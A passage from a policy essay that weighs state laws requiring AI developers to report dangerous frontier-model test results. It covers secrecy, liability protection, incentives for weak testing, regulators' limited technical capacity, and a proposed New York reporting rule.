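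This is a good reason to keep transcripts and attack methods out of most reports, but a weaker reason to withhold the finding itself, since no one could learn how to carry out the attack from the hospital example. If everything were classified, hospital managers and many state officials would not have the clearances to read a warning meant for them.

Companies also worry that a report could become evidence against them. O'Brien and colleagues expected vague rules to lead some companies to report nearly everything to avoid punishment for silence, and others to withhold reports that might not be legally protected. The New York and Illinois acts do not let private citizens sue over violations, but none of the three state laws gives a company immunity for the facts it reports. Limited protection for prompt, honest reports seems reasonable, as long as it doesn't cover liability for the harm itself.

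A duty to report crossed thresholds would also reward companies for weak elicitation, as the voluntary federal review does. Regulators could reduce this incentive by requiring companies to report all major tests, including those a model failed, and how much effort went into each. An official could then at least ask why a company spent two days on a test that took others two weeks.

The most serious objection is that officials can't judge these reports. California's emergency office and New York's financial regulator have no public record of testing frontier models. O'Brien and colleagues warn that too many reports can overwhelm the people who have to read them, citing the CyberTipline, the American system for reporting child sexual abuse material. New York and Illinois can charge large developers for the cost of running their laws, which should help them hire specialists. The offices could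 also forward difficult reports to a technical body such as CAISI, but no state law requires this, and CAISI is itself short of staff and money.

New York could be the first to try a better reporting arrangement, because its office can start writing rules in January 2027. A rule could require large developers to report within 72 hours when a test result meets a threshold in their own framework, and to list their other major tests every quarter. A company might argue in court that the legislature did not intend to allow such a requirement, since the act's examples of additional reports concern incidents and frameworks. Congress could also block the rule by suspending state AI laws, as one federal draft would.
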